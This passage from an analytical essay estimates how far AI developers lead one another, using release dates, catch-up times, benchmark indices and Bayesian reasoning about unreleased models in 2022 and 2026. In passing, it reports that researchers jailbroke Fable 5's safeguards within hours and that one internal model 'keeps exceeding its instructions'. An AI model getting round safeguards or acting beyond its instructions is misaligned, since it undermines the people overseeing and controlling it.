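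By a rough calculation, that would require efficiency to grow about 29-fold a year. This assumes that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that Anthropic's compute used to grow 4.1-fold a year and its efficiency threefold, for a combined growth of 12.3-fold. Progress 1.9 times as fast then means a combined growth of 12.3^1.9, or about 118-fold, and if compute still grows 4.1-fold, efficiency must account for the remaining 29-fold. That is so far above the earlier estimates that it casts some doubt on the assumptions, or on whether the index measures recent progress evenly. If the 29-fold figure were right, a threefold efficiency advantage would give a technical lead of under three months.

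More efficient training can itself depend on chips. The AI assistance that METR credits with most of the acceleration uses computing power that doesn't count as training compute. A developer with more chips could use them to speed up its research, and an outsider who looked only at its training runs would credit the researchers for the improvement.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Catch-up time is easier to observe than compute. It is the time between one developer releasing a model with a given capability and another releasing a model that matches it. Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight models, because open-weight developers are nearly always the ones catching up.

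Epoch finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the closed frontier on average, with a gap of 8 ECI points. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with an ECI of 151.6, five months after Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model above that level.

The two averages, 8 points and four months, are only roughly consistent. Epoch puts progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Gaining 8 points in four months would take a rate of 24 points a year. The frontier may have risen unusually fast in 2026, and the averages need not agree exactly because scores jump when new models are released. A lag in months calculated from a gap in points is therefore less reliable than one taken from release dates.

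Another analysis, covering 17 benchmarks, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions testers keep secret. For each of several score levels on a benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that level. It excludes levels that no open-weight model has reached yet, so it covers only gaps that have already closed, and current gaps could take longer to close.

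The most likely reason for the difference is that developers can train on public questions, or on tasks that closely resemble them, and the analysts suspect open-weight developers of doing so. But all three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis are private, so open-weight models may lag further on private benchmarks simply because they are worse at reasoning tasks. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also often run Chinese models through outside hosting services, which sometimes introduce faults that lower the score. Even so, the private figure is probably closer to the lag that a customer would notice on unfamiliar work.

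*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. It finds that in each era, open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous one to match that era's first leading closed model.

| First closed model of the era | Open-weight model that matched it | Catch-up time |
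|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the measured lag depends on the choice of model and test. Open-weight models needed six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks. The original R1 had passed o1-preview at several score levels in January 2025, after 4.3 months, but it was still 12 points behind on SemiAnalysis's combined score. SemiAnalysis's staff also still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 beats it on their own benchmarks.

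Catch-up times may have fallen partly because developers release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that leading developers released a model every 213 days in the first era and every 51 days in the third. If an improvement is equally likely to be ready at any point between releases, it waits half the interval on average, or 107 days in the first era and 26 in the third. If followers sped up their releases as much, catch-up times would have fallen by nearly three months without any change in technology.

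### How a release helps the follower

Once a developer releases a model, rivals can distil it by training their own models on its answers to many thousands of requests. These answers give them examples of good work that would otherwise be expensive to produce. Rivals can also study what the model does well and guess how its developer achieved it. Cloutier and colleagues describe each era as beginning with a research advance by a leading developer, which others then reverse-engineer.

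Training compute understates the total compute needed to produce a model made this way, because it leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce", so in their data a developer that learns from a stronger model looks like one with better methods. The same could be true of Kimi K2.5.

The evidence on copying is mostly indirect. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish worried that publishing Anthropic's methods would hand rivals "a roadmap", which implies that he thinks they could use one. But followers don't always need the leader's model. By mid-2024, before o1-preview came out, every major developer was already publishing research on letting models reason for longer. DeepSeek could have built much of R1 from that work.

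Copying makes catch-up time a poor measure of how far behind the follower was when the leader released. Suppose A finishes a model on 1 January, and B would need nine more months to match it without copying. Access to A's model doubles B's speed, and B releases as soon as it finishes.

| | A releases on 1 January | A releases on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| B matches A's model | Mid-May | Mid-July |
| A's technical lead | 4.5 months | 6.5 months |
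| A's public lead, or B's catch-up time | 4.5 months | 2.5 months |

By waiting, A lengthens its technical lead by two months and shortens its public lead by two months. An observer who measured only catch-up time would conclude that A was further ahead when it released sooner, even though its technical lead was smaller then. Releasing sooner reduces a developer's technical lead somewhat and also makes that lead easier to see.

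The effect should be largest for general releases. A limited release such as Mythos Preview gives rivals few answers to train on, although they can still see from the published scores what is possible.

### Matches that come too soon for copying

A rival that wants to copy a new model has to study it, collect its answers, and then train, test and release its own. The later steps alone usually take weeks or months. Anthropic took 15 weeks between the first internal use of a Mythos model and the general release of Fable 5. So when a rival matches a new model within a few weeks, it almost certainly did most of the work before that model came out.

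Competing developers have several times released models with similar scores within weeks of each other. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, with ECI scores of 155.3 and 155.9. Neither company could have copied a model that came out on the same day. On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, and 23 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released the week before Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 149.7.

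However, a company could match a competitor quickly without already having a finished model. If it had a strong base model, it could improve its post-training in a few weeks using the competitor's ideas or answers from the competitor's model. It could also have already finished a model and released it sooner than planned because a competitor had just moved ahead. In either case, most of the technology already existed, and the catch-up time mainly measures how long the follower's last steps before release took.

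GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, so Google's technical lead at that level was at most those 23 days plus the time it had Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it.

Slower matches are harder to interpret. After four to eight months, a follower could have copied the leader, made the same advance independently, or finished its model early and held it back. Knowing when the follower finished pretraining would rule out some of these explanations. GPT-5.5 is a useful case because Epoch dates its release to 23 April 2026, only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 later tied with the April version of Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's network test. Ordinary customers had no access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's next model, probably GPT-5.5, had reportedly finished pretraining in March. On that test at least, OpenAI had caught up through its own work before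 the public knew about Mythos Preview.

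## Testing the two explanations on 2022 and 2026

When developer A releases the best model on the market, its rival B may be behind, with nothing as good even internally, or B may be holding back a model that would match A's. If B releases a matching model within a few weeks, that suggests it was holding back, because it must have done most of the work before A's release. We can weigh other evidence the same way, by asking how likely it would be under each explanation.

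The procedure below addresses only whether B had a matching model, not why it was behind or why it held back.

### How to weigh the evidence

An observer should first specify the two developers, the date and the capability level. In 2022, for instance, the answer for a fluent chatbot is different from the answer for a model as good as GPT-4. Writing down the probabilities before looking up what happened also helps, because almost any outcome can seem predictable afterwards.

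| Evidence | Expected if B was holding back | Expected if B was behind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date when B's staff first used a model at this level | Before A's release | After A's release | Companies rarely publish it, and early versions may be weaker |
| The same test on A's released model and B's internal one | Similar scores, or B ahead | B clearly lower | May cover only one field |
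| Time until B releases a match | Often weeks | Usually months | B may stay reluctant, or may be only a few weeks behind |
| A's position after it pauses releases but keeps developing | A's next model is level with B's or worse | A's next model is clearly ahead again | A may have paused training too |

A reliable internal date nearly settles the matter on its own. Without one, an observer has to combine weaker clues, and Bayes' rule gives the way to do it:

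odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if B was holding back / probability if B was behind)

Suppose the observer starts with even odds and thinks the probability that B matches A's model within four weeks is 0.6 if B is holding back and 0.2 if B is behind. If B matches it in that time, the odds become 0.6 / 0.2, or 3 to 1 in favour of holding back, which is a 75% chance. If B doesn't, the odds become 0.4 / 0.8, or 1 to 2, and the chance that B is holding back falls from 50% to 33%.

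These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has enough past cases with known internal dates to measure them. The 0.2 is especially uncertain, because a rival that is only two weeks behind could also match A within four weeks. If the true figure is 0.4, the same match gives odds of only 1.5 to 1. Quick matches by rivals that are slightly behind should also be more common now that the leading developers release models every few weeks.

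An observer can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose B's new model ties with A's on the Epoch Capabilities Index and then on the Artificial Analysis index. Multiplying the odds by three again would give 9 to 1, which is far too confident because both rankings tested the same two models. The observer should ask how likely the second tie was, given the first. If that probability was 0.9 for a rival that was holding back and 0.8 for one that was behind, the odds that B was holding back rise only from 3 to about 3.4 to 1. The same reasoning applies to five news stories based on one leak.

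### ChatGPT, Claude and LaMDA

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The model behind it was from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early that year, and developers had been able to pay for GPT-3.5 models since March. ChatGPT added training for conversation and a free website, so it widened access much more than it improved the best technology available to the public. Much of the public nevertheless concluded that OpenAI was far ahead.

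At least two other companies already had chatbots:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Google presents LaMDA, a model built for conversation |
| March 2022 | OpenAI begins selling access to GPT-3.5 models |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4; Google lets a few outsiders try LaMDA |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
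| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller LaMDA |

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had chosen to use the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Google's staff were using LaMDA by June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, published his conversations with it and claimed it was sentient. After ChatGPT came out, Google executives told staff that a chatbot that gave wrong answers could damage the company's reputation.

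Judging only by how soon rivals matched ChatGPT would have given the wrong answer. Claude came out 104 days after ChatGPT, and Bard 111 days after. With the illustrative probabilities above, the lack of a match within four weeks would have lowered the chance that Anthropic and Google were holding back to 33%, even though both had working chatbots before ChatGPT existed. A company that is reluctant to release a model doesn't become willing as soon as a rival launches one, and it also has to find servers and build a product, so a slow match is much weaker evidence than a fast one.

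However, the dates don't establish that the unreleased models were as good as ChatGPT. The evidence that Claude was as good is fairly strong. In early Chatbot Arena votes in May 2023, users ranked it below GPT-4 but above GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Anthropic had worked on Claude for about another year by then, so the spring 2022 version was probably worse than the one users ranked.

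LaMDA is a more doubtful case. Early users generally found Bard, which ran on LaMDA, weaker than ChatGPT, and Google moved it to another model, PaLM 2, within two months. Google had chosen a smaller version of LaMDA for Bard because it needed less computing power, so the full model may have been more capable. Google also had a very large base model, PaLM, by April 2022. Google may have matched OpenAI in pretraining but been behind in turning a base model into a good assistant.

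METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic includes a model called "Unreleased 2022" besides the recent internal models, according to The Indian Express. This adds a little support for Anthropic's account that it had technology in 2022 that it didn't sell, and it comes from an outside group with access to the company's records. But the name alone doesn't establish that this model was the early Claude, or how it compared with GPT-3.5.

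Working backwards from Anthropic's later progress wouldn't reliably show how good its 2022 model was either. According to Infobae, METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's models improved faster before then, extending the slower trend back to 2022 would overestimate that model.

Some people in the field have speculated that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude or saw a demonstration, and that this partly prompted ChatGPT, but nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, Anthropic's unreleased model helped a rival launch first, since withholding a model from customers doesn't always stop competitors from learning what is possible.

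### GPT-4 was already finished

OpenAI was also holding back a stronger model of its own. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three to four months before releasing ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 between 6.4 and 7.4 months after training ended. Microsoft gave some users an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot from February 2023 but didn't confirm this until March.

GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, the model that OpenAI first put in ChatGPT. METR later estimated how long a software task each model could complete half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. In the original version of that measure, GPT-3.5 managed 36 seconds and GPT-4 about five minutes. OpenAI had therefore released sooner than its rivals and also had a stronger model in reserve. Someone who knew in December 2022 that Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot, but didn't know about GPT-4,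 could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI led only because it was more willing to release.

What happened next allows a rough estimate of OpenAI's technical lead. GPT-4 had the top ECI score for 352 days after its release, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 had already existed for 195 to 225 days when OpenAI released it. Claude 3 Opus therefore came out 18 to 19 months after GPT-4 finished training. Subtracting the time Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus, or an equally good model, before releasing it gives OpenAI's lead over Anthropic at GPT-4's level:

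| Time Anthropic had a model at GPT-4's level before release | OpenAI's technical lead over Anthropic |
|---|---|
| None | 18 to 19 months |
| 6 months | 12 to 13 months |
| 12 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 18 months | 0 to 1 month |

Anthropic would not have been behind OpenAI technologically only if it had a model as good as GPT-4 in August 2022 and left it unreleased for a year and a half while selling weaker ones. That is very hard to believe of a company that needed revenue and investment. If Anthropic's release delay was similar to the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was two to nine months, OpenAI's technological lead was nine to 17 months.

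The same argument applies to Google, which had promised investors and the public that it would catch up and took longer than Anthropic to pass GPT-4 on this index. ChatGPT had removed much of the reason for caution, because rivals could no longer prevent a race by waiting. When companies try hard to release competitive models and still fail for most of a year, the best explanation is that they don't have any to release.

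The answer therefore depends on the capability level. For a useful chatbot, OpenAI led Anthropic mainly because it released sooner (about 85% confidence). That is probably also why it led Google, but the confidence is only about 60% because Bard was weak. At GPT-4's level, OpenAI had a technical lead over both (about 95%). These percentages, and those for the later cases, are judgements rather than outputs of the formula. The evidence here doesn't show how much of the GPT-4 lead came from better research and how much from the computing power Microsoft supplied.

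### Mythos behind the public rankings

In early 2026 the roles reversed. From February to June, OpenAI had the released model with the highest ECI, first GPT-5.3 Codex and later GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February.

Anthropic also looked slower in other rankings. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied at 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in early April. Anthropic's best entry, Opus 4.6, had 53, and Meta's new Muse Spark had 52. A customer could reasonably have called Anthropic the third-best developer in the same week that it published scores for Claude Mythos, which beat both leading models, often by wide margins.

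Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as well as a leak, shows the gap between internal and outside use. Its chart of code output marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the later preview for selected organisations.

#### The delay was larger than the score gap

Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. At the usual 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves by

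14 × 105 / 365 ≈ 4 points

in that time. The public gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro was only about a point at most, and which of them led depended on the edition of Epoch's scores.

If Anthropic had released a model with Fable 5's score of about 161 in late February, the model would have scored about five points above GPT-5.3 Codex, a lead of more than four months at the usual rate of improvement. By June most of that lead had gone, because OpenAI had kept releasing better models. So the two companies looked almost equal in the June ranking, even though Anthropic might have had a comfortable lead in February.

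But customers got a later version in June than Anthropic's staff had in February, and Anthropic had more than three months to improve it. If the February version was two points worse than Fable 5, it would have scored about 159, roughly the same as the standard GPT-5.5. If it was four points worse, it would have been slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March, and Anthropic's technical lead at that level would have been five weeks at most. The April system card makes a four-point difference less likely, since Mythos Preview was already far ahead of GPT-5.4 on several difficult tests, but those tests leaned towards coding, where the model was unusually strong.

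Release dates can also make a jump look like ordinary progress. Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 when it came out on 5 February, and Fable 5 scored about 161 in June. That is a rise of about 17 points a year, only a little above the usual rate. By Anthropic's internal figures, however, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. Much of the difference between these two estimates comes from dating the gain to June instead of February.

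#### What OpenAI had by then

Anthropic's February date limits its lead only if the date of an OpenAI match is also known. Epoch dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. Suppose the Pro version came out on the same day, and treat it, Fable 5 and the February model as equally capable. Then

Anthropic's technical lead = 58 days − OpenAI's release delay

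If OpenAI released its model without delay, Anthropic's lead was about two months. If OpenAI had its model internally for a month before release, the lead was about one month. If OpenAI's delay was 105 days, the same as Anthropic's, OpenAI was 47 days ahead. The public dates are consistent with all three cases.

The evidence about OpenAI's delay comes from reports on Spud, which was probably GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that Spud had finished pretraining by late March. When OpenAI closed its video service Sora on 24 March, it said it needed the chips for other work, including Spud, according to R&D World. Sora had reportedly been costing about $1 million a day. Since OpenAI still needed chips for Spud in late March, it probably had not finished the model months earlier. If OpenAI's staff began using it around the end of March, Anthropic's lead was about one month.

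GPT-5.5 did as well as the April version of Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's network test. Mythos Preview was older, so this result supports a short lead for Anthropic rather than no lead. Anthropic could also have been further ahead in software repair than in hacking. OpenAI might have had another strong internal model that it never released, and nobody outside the company can rule that out.

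Anthropic's view of the race also suggests that its rivals were close. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* paraphrases the company as saying in June that a halt by one developer would change who leads without achieving anything wider. A halt would change the leader quickly only if a rival was close behind. The argument deserves limited weight because it is convenient for a company that doesn't want to stop. It also concerned a halt in development, not a delay in release.

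#### Was it just a bigger model?

Anthropic may have got ahead with Mythos by using more computing power. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, guesses from Anthropic's total supply of chips that the model took about 10^27 FLOP to train. That is twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 and about 15 times its estimate for GPT-5.

Such a figure would roughly match the long-run growth in training compute across the industry. It could still be above the trend for Anthropic, whose leaked drafts described Mythos as a new class of model, larger than its Opus models. If so, according to the analysis, the jump might be temporary, and later models might improve more slowly as compute returned to trend.

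Evidence from later in the year counts against this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and the newer internal models continued at the faster pace. thezvi quotes METR as thinking that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, when Anthropic would have been preparing Mythos. Those causes could include better research methods and more staff. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so Anthropic might still have used more compute for Mythos than OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. Nobody has published a good estimate for either.

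The jump may also be overstated. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own index compared with Epoch's. A lead calculated from Anthropic's figures should therefore carry less weight than one that also appears in outside tests.

#### Why the motive doesn't matter for the dates

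When Mythos leaked, Anthropic said it was "being deliberate about how we release it" because of the model's capabilities, according to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*. Others suspected commercial motives. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* shows why the motive is hard to determine. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 against its use in frontier AI development, while its own researchers used Fable and the still unreleased Mythos for that work. The stated reason was national security, but a wish to keep competitors from catching up would have led to the same policy.

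To estimate the technical lead, an observer only needs to know when each company had its model. Whether a company withheld its model for safety or for advantage doesn't affect the estimate, but it helps predict what the company will do next. A cautious company is likely to release its model once its safeguards work, while one that wants to protect its lead is likely to wait until a rival comes close.

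If the restrictions on Fable 5 kept a rival from using it for research, the rival would get less help from its release, and a quick match would be stronger evidence of independent work. The effect is limited because a determined competitor might have got round the safeguards. Transformer also reports that researchers at the AI Security Institute did so within hours, though using a jailbroken model for months of research is harder than getting it to answer a few forbidden questions.

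If Anthropic still looked strong when access to Fable 5 resumed after its suspension in June, that would be poor evidence about who had the better technology. The suspension lasted only about 18 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the US government was also restricting GPT-5.6, so OpenAI couldn't freely take advantage of Anthropic's absence. The essay adds that the export controls may also have delayed Fable's internal use but didn't delay its development.

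Anthropic was probably ahead internally at the start of March (about 70%), and OpenAI had the best released model mainly because Anthropic waited longer to release. Anthropic's lead was most likely one to two months. A lead of more than three months across most kinds of work is unlikely (about 10%), because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 so soon afterwards. The main reason this conclusion could be wrong is that OpenAI may already have been using GPT-5.5, or something better, by late February.

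### Both companies hold models back

By autumn 2026, both companies had models they weren't selling. Anthropic had Models 2, 3 and 4. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and was using a stronger, unreleased model for mathematics. Learning that one company has a secret model therefore does little to change the estimate of who leads.

An observer needs to know how far each company's best internal model is ahead of its best release. Call this difference its reserve. On any common scale,

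internal gap = public gap + (Anthropic's reserve − OpenAI's reserve)

where both gaps are positive if Anthropic is ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led it by 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index. If Anthropic had a reserve of 4 points and OpenAI one of 8, OpenAI would be a point ahead internally. With equal reserves, Anthropic would still be 3 points ahead.

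On the same version of the index, OpenAI's best released score rose from 57 with GPT-6 Astra to 62 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released 75 days later. At that rate, 3 points take only about 45 days. OpenAI would therefore be ahead internally if its reserve exceeded Anthropic's by more than about 45 days of progress.

That is quite possible. OpenAI's mathematics model was already solving a famous problem in early September, 70 days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. OpenAI's loss figures also show its next base model clearly ahead of the one in GPT-6.2. But Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October, after two other models. The two companies have not reported scores for these models on the same test.

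Leaks are hard to use as evidence even about a single company. The Indian Express notes that METR referred to Anthropic's models by codenames it understood to be different from the company's internal ones. If a later leak names a new Claude model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether METR already counted it. Counting the same model twice would overstate Anthropic's reserve of unreleased models.

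#### What the public order can still show

Despite these gaps in the evidence, the order of released models is informative about several things:

- A release sets a minimum. By 17 November, OpenAI had at least the technology behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points, so it had at least that level too.
- A match puts an upper limit on the other company's lead at that level. GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on the revised index in September, so both companies had reached that general level by then. It says much less about their newest models.
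- Very large gaps are probably real. A developer whose best release scores 26, as Mistral's did in one snapshot of the same company's index, would have to be hiding an enormous amount of progress to rival Fable 5.2. It would also be giving up a great deal of revenue to do so.
- The order reflects what each company is able and willing to sell. A company with a brilliant internal model that keeps exceeding its instructions can't yet offer that model's full ability to customers.

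OpenAI's interrupted releases are a natural test of whether a lead survives a pause. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. The new model was clearly better than GPT-6 Astra but did not take first place. OpenAI had been level with Anthropic in September by this measure, so it had no clear lead to lose.

The shelved release doesn't explain all of the November deficit, because GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model and its score reflects what OpenAI could offer by mid-November. The company's pauses in training are a better explanation, because they delayed work on new models. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower score to get a model that stayed within its limits, or Anthropic may have improved faster. The public ranking can't distinguish between these explanations, and a 3-point gap is small enough that a mixture of them could account for it.

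#### Who was better placed to build the next model

Companies can also get more out of a model than customers do. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, gives a rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, which suggests that the difference can be very large. Two companies with equally good models could therefore get very different amounts of research from them if one had more spare chips.

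METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is the best evidence about this kind of lead, but there is no equivalent assessment of OpenAI. The cause is hard to measure even inside Anthropic. The Associated Press quotes the company's Sam McCandlish as saying that AI was speeding up its research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI also showed signs of faster progress, including a steep fall in pretraining loss, but this is a different measure from METR's, so an observer can't use the two to calculate the gap between the companies.

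The news reports about unreleased models in November don't help much either. Many of them repeat the same Axios investigation, so counting each as new evidence would be the mistake described earlier. More importantly, according to the investigation, both companies had much stronger models. If that is about equally likely whichever company is ahead, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly move.

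Both companies almost certainly had better models internally than they were selling (over 95%). Anthropic probably had the most capable generally available model in mid-November (about 75%). The main evidence is that Fable 5.2 led on a broad set of tests that neither company ran. The chance that Anthropic also had the best internal model was only about 55%, and running both companies' newest models on the same test could easily move that estimate to 80% or 30%.
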